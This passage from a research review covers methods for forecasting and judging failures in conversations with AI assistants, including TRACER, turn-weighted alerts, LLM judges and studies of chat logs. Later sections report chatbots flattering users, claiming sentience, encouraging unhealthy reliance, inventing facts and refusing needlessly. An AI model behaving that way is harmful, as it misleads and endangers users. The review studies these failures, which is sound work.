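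Only the whole conversation is labeled, so the researchers copy that label to every prefix. A similar method caused many false alarms when Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard went back more than three comments in quarrels, but it can work in principle. Suppose 100 conversations open similarly and 20 of them fail. The model is trained on that opening 20 times with the label for failure and 80 times with the label for success, so its training error is lowest if it predicts a 20% chance of failure.

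TRACER's actual scores are higher because failures are less common, so training counts each one about four times as heavily as a success. This raises the ideal score for the same opening from 20% to (4 × 20) / (4 × 20 + 80) = 50%. The scores therefore aren't probabilities, though they can still rank conversations by risk.

TRACER's input is mainly a running record of the user's request, such as "area: north, price: cheap", and five numbers for each exchange (one message from each side). The numbers include how many details keep changing and what share of the required details the user has supplied. The input contains little of what the speakers write. The table shows how TRACER's forecasts improve as it gets more of each conversation. AUC is the chance that a failing conversation gets a higher score than a successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

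| Share of conversation seen | AUC | Failures caught | Share of alerts that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 | 13% | 51% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 0.72 | 23% | 50% | 80.2% |
| 75% | 0.81 | 39% | 57% | 82.0% |
| 100% | 0.82 | 50% | 55% | 82.0% |

Some of the signal TRACER uses to forecast failure is available after a quarter of the conversation, and most of it is available by three-quarters. Its accuracy is less impressive than it looks because never raising an alert would score about 80%.

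These results also depend on a correct record of the request. When a language model wrote the record instead, as would happen in a real service, TRACER's AUC over all prefixes fell from 0.74 to 0.62.

When TRACER runs during a live conversation, it can raise an alert after any exchange. With a strict threshold, it caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 14.1% of successful conversations. With a lower threshold, on a separate set of conversations, it caught 80% of failures but had a false positive rate of 47%. The figures below apply those rates to 1,000 conversations of which 200 fail, alongside the results for Reddit quarrels recalculated for the same base rate.

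| Forecaster | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER, strict threshold | 108 | 113 | 49% |
| TRACER, lower threshold | 160 | 373 | 30% |
| Gemma2 on quarrels | 152 | 274 | 36% |
| Student players on quarrels, round two | 111 | 125 | 47% |

Failed bookings seem roughly as hard to forecast as quarrels. The comparison slightly favors TRACER, which can raise its alert after the last exchange, whereas the quarrel forecasters never see the attack itself.

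### Learning which turns matter

Copying the final label to every prefix doesn't help the model find the moment when things went wrong. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, looked for that moment in five kinds of data. They gave three language models complete records of 100 failed cases of each kind and asked how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns got a high rating, and the first of these came between 59% and 84% of the way through. A human annotator who rated 50 of the cases found a similar pattern. The models and the annotator all knew the ending, so a live forecaster might find the signs even harder to spot.

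Their method, which they call weakly supervised because it needs only final outcomes, learns to weight the turns. One network gives each turn a risk score between 0 and 1, and another gives it a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The forecast for the whole case is

forecast = weight₁ × risk₁ + weight₂ × risk₂ + … + weightₙ × riskₙ

Suppose a call has four turns. Three are routine, each with a weight of 0.05 and a risk of 0.2. In the other, the system rejects the only time the caller can manage, and that turn has a weight of 0.85 and a risk of 0.9. The routine turns add 0.03 to the forecast and the rejection adds 0.765, for a total of about 80%. Training compares this forecast with the real outcome and adjusts both networks, so weight tends to move toward the turns that help predict failure.

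These weights depend on the complete record, which a live monitor doesn't have. The researchers therefore train another network to estimate each turn's weight from the conversation so far. They keep the ten largest contributions and combine them with a forecast from the simpler copied-label method. The table shows each method's best accuracy, regardless of how late the alerts came.

| Data | What counts as failure | Share that fail | Copied labels only | With weighted turns |
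|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support chats | The problem isn't resolved | 50% | 69.5% | 81.3% |
| Calls to an automated booking line | The caller hangs up late or asks for a human | 33% | 68.9% | 79.7% |
| Requests to donate to charity | The other person declines | 46% | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| AI agents using apps | The task isn't completed | 60% | 74.8% | 76.8% |
| AI agents in a text-based household | The task isn't completed | 33% | 92.5% | 94.6% |

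For the booking calls, copied labels did barely better than never raising an alert, which would score about 67%. Weighting the turns helped a lot for these calls and for customer support, but much less elsewhere.

Waiting for strong evidence makes alerts more accurate but can make them too late to be useful. Baidya and colleagues measure this tradeoff with a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a monitor can be both accurate and early. On the booking calls, a monitor that used only the weighted evidence reached 81.1% accuracy but scored 0.12 because its alerts came so late. The combined forecast was slightly less accurate, at 79.7%, but scored 0.51.

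They then trained a separate program to decide when to raise the alert. A wrong decision carries a penalty of α, a setting between 0 and 1, and each turn of waiting carries a penalty of (1 − α)/T, where T is the length of a long conversation of that kind. If α is 0.8 and T is 20, the penalty is 0.8 for a mistake and 0.01 for a turn of waiting, so waiting ten turns is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a mistake by at least 12.5 percentage points. This program raised the balance score on the booking calls to 0.58, and an operator can change α without retraining it.

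The researchers also asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate the chance of failure after each turn. The model they selected for customer support reached 87.2%, about the same as the specially trained program, but the one they selected for the booking calls reached only 72.7%. The records of those calls contain labels such as "ask time preference" instead of what people said, which probably made them harder to judge.

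### The assistant can change its reply

A company can rewrite its own assistant's reply before sending it, which a moderator can't do with someone's comment. Ghassel and colleagues propose having a small model check each draft reply and pass it to a larger model for rewriting if a breakdown looks likely. TRACER responds to an alert by asking the user to confirm or supply a detail, so a false alarm leads to one unnecessary question. The TRACER paper tests this only on stored conversations, and Baidya and colleagues measured the alerts but not what anyone did about them. It is therefore still unknown whether such warnings lead to fewer failures.

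Companies can also run the same situation repeatedly. Baidya and colleagues had seven models attempt each of 90 app tasks five times. With enough runs from one prefix, researchers could compare the forecast with how often the agent fails, instead of with a single ending. They can't rerun a Reddit argument from its third comment. If the conversation involves a person, though, repeating it requires a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and may not behave like a real one. Mayr and colleagues found that their simulated users had a more varied vocabulary than real people.

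Forecasts go out of date when the assistant changes, and none of these studies tested a forecaster before and after an update. TRACER did reasonably well on one new collection of conversations (AUC 0.77) but no better than guessing on another (0.49), although each collection also defined failure differently.

### Quiet failures and silent exits

A failed conversation with an assistant may contain nothing as obvious as an attack on Reddit, which is visible in the text and which a moderator may remove. TRACER missed a failure in which the user moved smoothly from discussing a hotel to an attraction to a taxi but did not get what they wanted. Studies of real chat logs have also found quiet failures. The politeness cues that helped with Wikipedia quarrels may be of little use here, since people normally ask assistants direct questions.

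Users also leave without explaining why. Someone who hangs up on a booking line before getting an appointment has given a fairly clear sign of failure, but in an ordinary chat, a user who has the answer and a user who has given up both stop typing. In the Alexa data, conversation length barely correlated with the user's rating (0.095). Ratings can mislead as well. Choi and colleagues examined 20 written comments from users at each rating level, and 40% of those who had given four stars out of five were dissatisfied.

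### What carries over from research on quarrels

When one speaker is a machine, researchers can still train a forecaster on final outcomes and let it update after every message. The method's main weaknesses also remain, since early signs are faint and a threshold that catches most failures raises many false alarms. The student players seemed able to sense when an argument would cool down, but that skill may not apply here. When a confused booking conversation recovers, it is usually because someone supplies the right detail, so a rater would have to judge whether the assistant is likely to ask for it.

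The largest gap is that none of this research shows whether people can foresee an assistant's failures. DBDC's annotators rated how hard it was to reply, and the 2026 studies tested only programs. Of the five kinds of data that Baidya and colleagues used, only the automated booking line clearly has a person talking to a machine. Pairs of people wrote the booking conversations and the charity requests, the support staff appear to be human, and the AI agents worked without a user.

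Choosing the outcome also takes more thought than it does with quarrels, because the two sides may want different things. In the charity data, a polite refusal counts as a failure, although the person who refused may be content. An assistant trained to avoid that outcome could learn to put more pressure on people. The opposite problem arises in the family conversation about the care-home bill, which a label based on completed tasks would count as a success because the man gets every draft he asks for.

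## Experiments that compare ratings of turns with ratings of conversations

There is little reason to forecast where a conversation is heading unless judging the whole conversation reveals something that ratings of individual replies miss. Several research groups have compared the two kinds of rating on the same chatbots or the same transcripts. In all of these experiments, raters judged the whole conversation after it had ended and nobody forecast where it was heading, so the results show what a wider view adds in hindsight.

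### Nine good replies and one fatal one

Suppose an assistant helps a woman plan how to take her father to a hospital appointment, and a rater grades each of its ten replies from 1 to 7. Nine replies get a 6. The other gets a 1 because the assistant misreads the hospital's letter and gives the wrong date. The average is (9 × 6 + 1) / 10 = 5.5, a good score. The table compares two versions of this conversation with two others.

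| What happens | Average | Minimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong date comes in reply 8, and they miss the appointment | 5.5 | 1 | Failure |
| The wrong date comes in reply 2, and the assistant corrects it in reply 3 | 5.5 | 1 | Success |
| Five replies get a 6 and five get a 5, but the assistant never asks whether the father can climb stairs, and he can't reach his hotel room | 5.5 | 5 | Failure |
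| All ten replies are correct but dull, and get a 5 | 5.0 | 5 | Success |

The average is the same for the first three conversations and lowest for the fourth, where nothing went wrong. The minimum is low for the conversation with the missed appointment, but it is just as low when the assistant corrects itself, and it doesn't reflect the problem with the stairs. The outcome separates the failures from the successes, but someone has to find out what happened after the conversation. It also doesn't show which reply to fix, and an assistant that stated a false date and then corrected it gets full marks.

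The average and the minimum of turn scores both work less well in longer conversations. If one fatal reply scores 1 and the other replies score 6, the average over *n* replies is 6 − 5/*n*, which rises from 5.5 with ten replies to 5.8 with thirty. The minimum becomes less reliable because longer conversations give raters more chances to make a mistake. If a rater wrongly scores 2% of good replies as 1, the minimum will be 1 in 18% of faultless ten-reply conversations and 45% of faultless thirty-reply conversations.

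### Predicting the rating of a whole conversation

In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023), Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues at Amazon tested several of these combinations on conversations with a voice assistant. Trained annotators read 3,569 finished conversations and rated each reply and then the whole conversation from 1 to 5. A conversation rated 3 or lower counted as defective. An existing model estimated the probability that each reply was defective, and the researchers checked how well different combinations of those probabilities identified the defective conversations.

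They compared these with a model they trained on 2,855 of the conversation-level ratings. It used the same information about single replies, along with the words of the whole conversation. They report results for the other 714 conversations.

| Method | Defective conversations found | Share of alerts that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the reply scores | 54% | 84% | 0.66 |
| Average with more weight on later replies | 63% | 83% | 0.72 |
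| Last reply only | 68% | 83% | 0.75 |
| Average or last reply above the threshold | 73% | 82% | 0.77 |
| Model trained on whole conversations | 83% | 78% | 0.81 |

The plain average missed nearly half of the defective conversations. In an example the researchers invented, a customer asks about a delivery, and the assistant handles the first and third requests well but can't say what is in the package. The three replies have defect probabilities of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.01, which average 0.27, well below the threshold of 0.5.

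The opposite error also occurs. In another of their examples, a user asks for the score of the Giants game, meaning the San Francisco baseball team, and gets the score for the New York football team. The user explains, and the assistant gives the right score. The conversation went well despite the failed first reply, since people often misunderstand each other and sort it out.

The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because the combinations had no training and used a fixed threshold. But the gap also appears in AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For conversations of up to three exchanges, AUC was 0.76 for the best combination and 0.79 for the trained model. For conversations of seven or more, it was 0.69 and 0.84, although there were only 30 of these. The annotators rated each conversation just after rating every reply in it, which probably made the two kinds of rating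 more similar.

Automatic measures of chatbot quality show a similar pattern. In *FineD-Eval* (2022), measures designed for whole conversations matched people's ratings of finished conversations better than measures designed for single replies did. *DynaEval* (2021) found that its own measure and an older one complemented each other for both single replies and whole conversations.

### Outside readers and the people who had the conversation

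How well an average of turn ratings matches a rating of the whole conversation may also depend on who rated the conversation. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) studied 687 spoken conversations between Alexa users and a chatbot. The users rated each conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. Annotators later read the transcripts, marked each reply as acceptable or not, and also rated each conversation as a whole.

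The share of acceptable replies correlated reasonably well with the annotators' ratings of the conversations, but not with the users' ratings. The team reported the correlations in a follow-up, *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022).

| Average over the conversation | Correlation with annotators' ratings | Correlation with users' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' marks for each reply | 0.50 | 0.16 |
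| How positive the user sounded in each message | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A correlation of 0.50 means that the marks account for about 25% of the variation in the annotators' ratings, compared with under 3% for the users' ratings. The 25% figure may be too high, because the same annotators marked the replies and rated the conversations, so it partly measures their own consistency.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap. Users were speaking and may have forgotten the early part of the conversation, whereas annotators could reread it. Annotators had only the transcript, so they couldn't hear irritation in a user's voice. Ratings on a five-point scale are also noisy. The second row of the table supports the point about tone, because the software that scored the users' messages analysed sound as well as words.

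So a company that averages turn-level ratings and checks the result against outside readers may conclude that the method works, when it has only shown that readers agree with each other. The users' reactions contained information about their satisfaction that the readers' ratings lacked. But users' ratings can also be wrong. The woman planning the hospital trip would probably rate the assistant highly if she did so before discovering that the date was wrong.

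The 2021 study also found that later replies had more effect on the conversation's rating. A plain average gives every reply the same weight, so it can't reproduce this. Giving later replies more weight only partly solves the problem. In the Amazon test, it raised F1 from 0.66 to 0.72, but using only the last reply gave 0.75.

It also isn't clear that later replies should count for more. People remember recent events better, and a reward model trained on their ratings would learn this bias, so an assistant could score well by ending pleasantly. But a late mistake often does more harm because there is less time to correct it, as with the wrong date in reply 8. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the early mistakes had been corrected, which neither an average nor a set of weights records.

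### Five ways to compare two chatbots

The best way to find out which of two chatbots is better depends on how they differ. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of asking crowdworkers. The chatbots are now obsolete, so the study is useful mainly for what it shows about the methods. The workers judged replies they had just read or conversations that had ended, and none forecast later turns.

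The five methods were:

- **Paired replies:** a worker chats with two bots at once, chooses the better of two replies at each turn, and continues from there.
- **Paired conversations:** a worker reads one finished conversation with each bot and chooses the better bot.
- **Paired self-chats:** the same, but each bot has been talking to a copy of itself.
- **Single replies:** a worker chats with one bot and marks whether each reply is good.
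- **Single conversations:** the same worker rates the bot from 1 to 5 at the end.

In the conversations between a worker and a bot, each side sent six messages. The researchers compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three alternatives that they expected to be worse. One was the same model without a minimum reply length, one was a much smaller model, and one was trained only on Reddit posts, with no further training on conversations. The table shows how often BlenderBot won when workers chose which bot they would prefer for a long conversation, or said whether they would like to have a long conversation with a given bot.

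| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the model without conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired replies | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Paired conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Paired self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Single replies | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Single conversations | 58% | 60% | 71% |

Choosing between replies was the best way to distinguish the model that had learned only from Reddit. Its replies often made little sense in context, and raters noticed this more when they were in the middle of a conversation and could see a better reply next to it than when they read a finished transcript. Comparing pairs of conversations worked well when models differed in the length of their replies, because a habit of writing short replies is easiest to see across a whole conversation. The smaller model was hard to distinguish by any method, but ratings of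 whole conversations did slightly better than ratings of replies on average over the three questions that workers answered.

The 93% figure exaggerates the advantage of paired replies. It is the share of conversations in which BlenderBot won more turns than its rival, leaving out the first reply. BlenderBot won 82% of individual choices, which is still the highest share in that column.

A turn-level rating can measure something trivial. BlenderBot won only 26% of first replies against the smaller model, apparently because it said "hi" or "hello" less often, a difference that matters little to the conversation as a whole.

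Smith and colleagues collected about 5.7 hours of work on paired replies, and 6.0 on paired conversations, for each pair of bots and each question. For the single-bot methods they collected 4.4 hours per bot, which covered all three questions and both kinds of rating. Comparing two bots on three questions therefore took about 17 hours with paired replies, 18 with paired conversations and 9 with the single-bot methods. These totals don't show which method is most efficient, because a method that takes fewer hours may fail to detect a difference between the bots. The time needed for a statistically significant result roughly followed the win rates, so no method was the most efficient for all three comparisons.

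Averaging the single-bot ratings of replies and conversations gave a significant result slightly sooner than using the conversation ratings alone, and much sooner than using the reply ratings alone.

### Scales and specific behaviours

Whether raters judge single replies or whole conversations may matter less than what they are asked to look for. For *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, each about 30 messages long. Paid annotators judged the finished conversations in four ways. They rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as relevance and consistency, rated each whole conversation on the same qualities, and compared conversations side by side. In the fourth method, called ABC-Eval, they marked whether each reply showed specific behaviours, such as contradicting an earlier message or ignoring what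 the user had just said.

Annotators agreed more about most of the behaviours than about most of the ratings and comparisons. Rating whole conversations instead of single replies made little difference to agreement. The annotators who marked behaviours had first passed a training exercise with known answers, which may partly explain their higher agreement. But "did the bot contradict itself?" is also a clearer question than "how consistent was the bot, from 1 to 5?"

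The behaviours also better predicted how the students had rated the quality of their own conversations. Failures of empathy, irrelevant replies, contradictions and errors of common sense were among the best predictors. The amount of factual knowledge a chatbot showed was a poor predictor, and side-by-side comparisons predicted quality worst.

Finch and colleagues then counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots each measure could distinguish, using 32 conversations per bot. Each row of the table gives the most sensitive matching behaviour.

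| Quality | Specific behaviour | Rating of each reply | Rating of the conversation | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 5 (contradicts itself) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Factual knowledge | 6 (gets a fact wrong) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Understanding emotions | 5 (lacks empathy) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Relevance | 2 (goes off topic) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall quality | – | 4 | 1 | 1 |

For overall quality, ratings of replies detected many more differences than ratings of conversations, partly because each conversation had about 15 replies and so supplied about 15 ratings instead of one. An annotator needed about 20 minutes to rate every reply in a conversation on all eight scales, about 15 minutes to mark the final set of behaviours, and under 3 minutes to rate the conversation as a whole. The researchers conclude that a single rating of the conversation may still be the most cost-effective way to measure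 overall quality, while marking behaviours is better for finding out what is wrong.

These results are another reason to ask for forecasts of specific events, although Finch and colleagues tested only judgments of what had already happened.

### Successful conversations with errors in them

Judging only the result of a conversation can hide serious mistakes. *TD-Eval* (Acikgoz, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a booking system that recommends a restaurant after its database search has found none. A later reply replaces the false information, and the conversation gets a perfect score on the standard automatic measures, which check only whether the user ended up with the right place and details. In another case, a shopping assistant says there are 12 kinds of T-shirt when there are 10. The automatic check passes this reply because it looks for the correct number anywhere in the text.

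These errors matter even if the user gets the booking, because the same system may invent a restaurant for the next user and never correct the mistake. Repaired errors therefore belong in a measure of how reliable the system is, but they matter little for judging whether this user got help.

In the TD-Eval method, the language model GPT-4o rates each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it fits the conversation, matches the database and follows the company's rules. It also compares finished conversations from different systems and picks the better one. The researchers checked the method against human ratings of 90 conversations, using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and suits lopsided ratings. On whole conversations, TD-Eval's agreement with people was 0.57, compared with 0.41 for the automatic success measures. Most of the gain came from restaurant, hotel and travel bookings. On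 conversations with shops and airlines, agreement was 0.47 for TD-Eval and 0.43 for the automatic measures.

The automatic measures are a weak baseline, though, because they check the final result and ignore most of what the system said. A person who read the whole conversation could also notice the invented restaurant. The study therefore shows that task success is too narrow a measure, but it doesn't show that conversation-level ratings miss errors.

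The two parts of TD-Eval also ranked some systems differently. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher average for single replies (4.39) than GPT-4o (4.20) or Mistral Large (4.24), but ranked below both when GPT-4o compared whole conversations. GPT-4o may have favoured its own conversations, but that wouldn't explain Mistral's result. The researchers suggest that Mistral Large recovers well from mistakes. The exact rankings are unreliable because the paper's text and results table differ, but Llama is below the other two in both.

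Small differences between averages are hard to interpret. When ten people rated the same five conversations for this study, nearly 90% of their ratings were 4 or 5. If almost every reply gets a 4 or 5, one disastrous reply has little effect on the average, so two systems can have similar scores even if they give disastrous replies at very different rates.

### Planting one flaw in one reply

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that judge finished conversations can find a single bad reply. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations in which a user asks an assistant about a research paper, a medical study or a company report. Both conversations in a pair are based on the same document, but in the worse one the assistant makes a mistake in one reply. Because the researchers chose the mistake in advance, they knew the right answer without asking human raters.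 After automatic checks and some manual ones, 652 pairs remained.

A judge reads both conversations and must name the better one, the flawed reply and the type of flaw. It gets credit only if all three are right, because a judge that picks the better conversation for the wrong reason may have guessed. The seven types of flaw include inventing an answer, forgetting an earlier instruction and failing to ask what an ambiguous question means.

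The researchers gave the 21 judges and the pairs ratings on one scale, like those of chess players. A judge with rating J gets a pair with difficulty D right with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

The table applies this formula to the strongest judge, one from the middle and the weakest, using a pair of median difficulty for each of two types of flaw.

| Judge | Assistant refused to answer needlessly | Assistant didn't ask for clarification |
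|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | over 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38% | 1% |

Judges found needless refusals and invented answers most easily, because a refusal stands out and they could check an invented answer against the document. Missing questions were the hardest to find, because a reply that fails to ask a needed question looks confident and helpful and contains nothing false. The same flaw occurred at turn 4 of the family conversation.

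Some of the difficulty may come from bad labels. The researchers checked 120 pairs by hand and removed 17 as wrongly labelled or ambiguous, 11 of them about missing questions. People can reasonably disagree about whether a request was unclear enough to need a question. The results also depended on which model wrote the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh among the judges and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the others hardly changed. Models released since then may find missing questions more easily.

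For 100 of the pairs, Tang and colleagues also had the judges score each conversation alone, from 1 to 10. On average, the strongest judge scored the good conversation over 4 points higher than the flawed one, but the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest. A weak judge can therefore read every reply and still give a seriously flawed conversation nearly full marks. This matters for training, which often requires scoring a conversation with nothing to compare it to.

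RankJudge can't show whether judging whole conversations finds failures that no single reply reveals. The researchers discarded any pair with a second flaw, so every failure is in a single reply, and a careful rater who graded each reply in context could find it. In the family conversation and the hotel with stairs, each reply was acceptable and the harm came from their combined direction. Planting a failure like that would be much harder, because researchers would have to agree that a conversation had gone wrong without being able to point to a faulty reply.

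## What logs of real use show

Researchers read logs, the saved conversations of people using real assistants, to learn which failures occur in ordinary use and whether users notice them. Planting a flaw in one reply makes a test easy to score, but it can't show either of these things. Nearly all the readers in the log studies judged finished conversations.

### Failures without a complaint

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call a failure invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no open sign of it. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their messages.

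Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the conversations in two stages. First, it and two other models tagged the turns of each conversation for 63 kinds of signal, such as the user expressing frustration or the assistant acknowledging a correction. Then Opus read a short report of those tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether the conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible. It found a failure in 62,557 conversations (63%).

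| Kind of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

A monitor that relies on user complaints would miss most of these failures. But in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no later message that could contain a complaint. In longer conversations, the monitor would miss 50% of the failures.

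As a check, GPT-5.4 also labeled 10,000 of the same conversations. The two models agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.84. When they read the conversations themselves instead of the report, kappa was only 0.62. The higher figure is partly due to both models using the same report, since they would tend to agree even where it was wrong. It also measures agreement between two models, not between people. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations while designing the categories, and found that checking even one thoroughly could take extensive research.

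Most of the invisible failures didn't need several turns to develop. The three most common kinds were the user leaving abruptly, the assistant answering a different question from the one the user meant, and the user accepting a wrong answer the assistant stated confidently. All three can happen in a single exchange, and a careful turn-level rater could catch the second and third. Counting the first as a failure is partly a guess, since people also leave when they have what they need. Failures that need several turns, such as the assistant contradicting itself, were less common.

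WildChat's assistants are old, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. Because this test covered only single replies, it can't show whether newer models also fail less over a long conversation.

Users who are unhappy with a reply often don't show it in their next message. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested whether models could pick out the messages that came straight after a dissatisfying reply, using 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked those replies. About 18% of user messages followed one. The score is roughly the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly, averaged over all thresholds, so guessing would get 18%. The best method got 33%, and GPT-5.1 got 26% from the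 user's message alone. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, just wrote "SHORTER", which could equally come from someone who is happy with the draft and wants to trim it.

### What only the user knew

In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked American college students to submit their own ChatGPT conversations through a browser extension over two weeks. The students rated their satisfaction with each conversation from 1 to 5 and noted what they had wanted and how it had gone. This produced 194 usable conversations from 25 students. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the notes or the rating showed that the student hadn't achieved their goal.

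The average rating was 4.19, yet 45 of the conversations (23.1%) were failures, which had an average rating of 3.02. Only 12 conversations got a 1 or a 2, so at least 33 of the failures got a 3 or higher, and a company that looked only for low ratings would have missed them.

In one case, a student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and nothing in the transcript suggested a problem. But the student's note said that the replies were helpful but inaccurate about 10% of the time, including some of the citations. The student had noticed a failure that neither the transcript nor the rating showed. Even with the notes, the researchers couldn't find a specific cause for 11 of the 45 failures, although the students were clearly dissatisfied.

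Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. A simple monitor could raise an alert whenever the user writes a second message. It would catch about 36 of the 45 failures, but would also flag about 83 of the 149 successful conversations, a false positive rate of 56%. It would mostly detect failures rather than forecast them, because a bad first reply is a common reason to write again.

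These figures come from one university, and the students chose which conversations to submit, so the failure rate for student use in general could be quite different.

### A judge with no connection to the alarm

Readers can spot some failures in a transcript by comparing turns. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one example, the customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Confirming is dangerous if the cart contains a latte but harmless if it contains black coffee, so a judge has to remember what is in the cart.

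In one batch of conversations, people who read the full transcripts found nine recurring problems. The automated quality check caught two of them, or 22%. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a later batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the check caught none.

The language model judging the conversations often detected the problems. It scored each conversation on three qualities (whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies) and wrote a note about any suspected bug. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes for 125. Of these, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, and the model filed 113 of those under the brand's tone, the loosest of the three categories. The final check used none of the scores or notes, because its designers had built it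 to fail a conversation only when the agent crashed, stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

The 22% is therefore weak evidence about how well a model can judge a long conversation. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the notes by keyword, which shows what the notes were about but not how many were correct. There is better evidence that the form the judge had to fill in lacked necessary categories. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people found across all batches concerned things the form didn't cover, such as the contents of the cart. Human raters with the same form would have had the same difficulty.

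The study is small, comes from a company called Lumivate, and covers one product. A test program generated the conversations, so no real customer got the wrong order, and the defects may be more or less common in conversations with real customers.

### Harm after a clean opening

Harm to a person's relationships or state of mind can build up over many replies that are each acceptable, whereas a failure in an ordering system usually happens at a definite moment. Two studies looked for early signs of such harm.

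In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants encourage unhealthy attachment. They listed things an assistant shouldn't do by default, such as flattering users, claiming to have feelings or presenting itself as a replacement for human company. They collected 229 WildChat conversations of two to five exchanges in which ChatGPT's first reply followed every rule but a later reply broke one. A rater who saw only the first exchange would have found no violations.

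The researchers gave 16 newer models the same conversations up to each user message and had them write the next reply. Grok-4.7, the best of them, broke at least one rule in 39% of the conversations, compared with 32% of the cases in a separate test that covered only opening messages. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to break a rule, so the higher share doesn't show that models get worse as a conversation goes on. The ranking of the models also changed somewhat. Claude Opus 4.6 was sixth on opening messages but 14th on the longer conversations, where it flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often.

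Each violation in this test is visible in a single reply, so a rater judging one turn at a time could catch it when it happens. The collection also leaves out conversations that never had a violation, so nobody can tell from it whether their openings differ from those of conversations that started clean and later had one.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a slower kind of harm in conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, two AI companion apps. Five annotators read 114 conversations and marked 14 behaviours that can be part of unhealthy reliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified. They separately marked signs of harm from the relationship with the AI. Agreement was good for such a subjective task, with a median alpha of 0.73 for the behaviours and 0.78 for the harms.

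At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but signs of harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%). Even if all 12 were among the 72, an alert triggered by any of the behaviours would be wrong five times out of six. This is unsurprising because the two most common behaviours were sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a real companion, which many people do without coming to harm. Five conversations contained 61% of the marked messages. Repetition is probably a better warning sign than any single message, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring combinations of behaviours.

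A single supportive reply to a lonely person is usually fine, but fifty may not be if each makes it a little easier for the person to avoid friends. Open language models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours fairly well, but they had access to up to five messages after the one being classified, which a live monitor wouldn't have.

### Delusional spirals

The most serious cases come from people who say a chatbot harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the logs of 19 such users, many through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly with GPT-4o. About half of the users had come to believe in a pseudoscientific discovery, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half had long discussions about whether the AI was sentient. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

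The researchers wrote definitions of 28 kinds of message and had a Gemini model label the logs. On a sample of 560 messages, agreement (kappa) was 0.61 among the human raters and 0.57 between the model and the human majority. The model's labels were nearly useless for some kinds of message. For example, its kappa with people was 0.08 for messages in which a chatbot exaggerated its abilities.

By these labels, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its own. Flattery and agreement appeared in more than 70% of the chatbot's messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot presented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

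Moore and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation. A chatbot's declaration of love may keep a user talking, or a user who is already absorbed may prompt the declaration and talk longer anyway. Longer conversations also aren't necessarily harmful.

Unlike most logs, these come with some information about what happened to the user. Journalists had investigated several of the cases, and their reporting matched the logs. But everyone in the sample had reported harm, so it includes no comparison group of people who had similar conversations and were fine.

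### What users thought at the time

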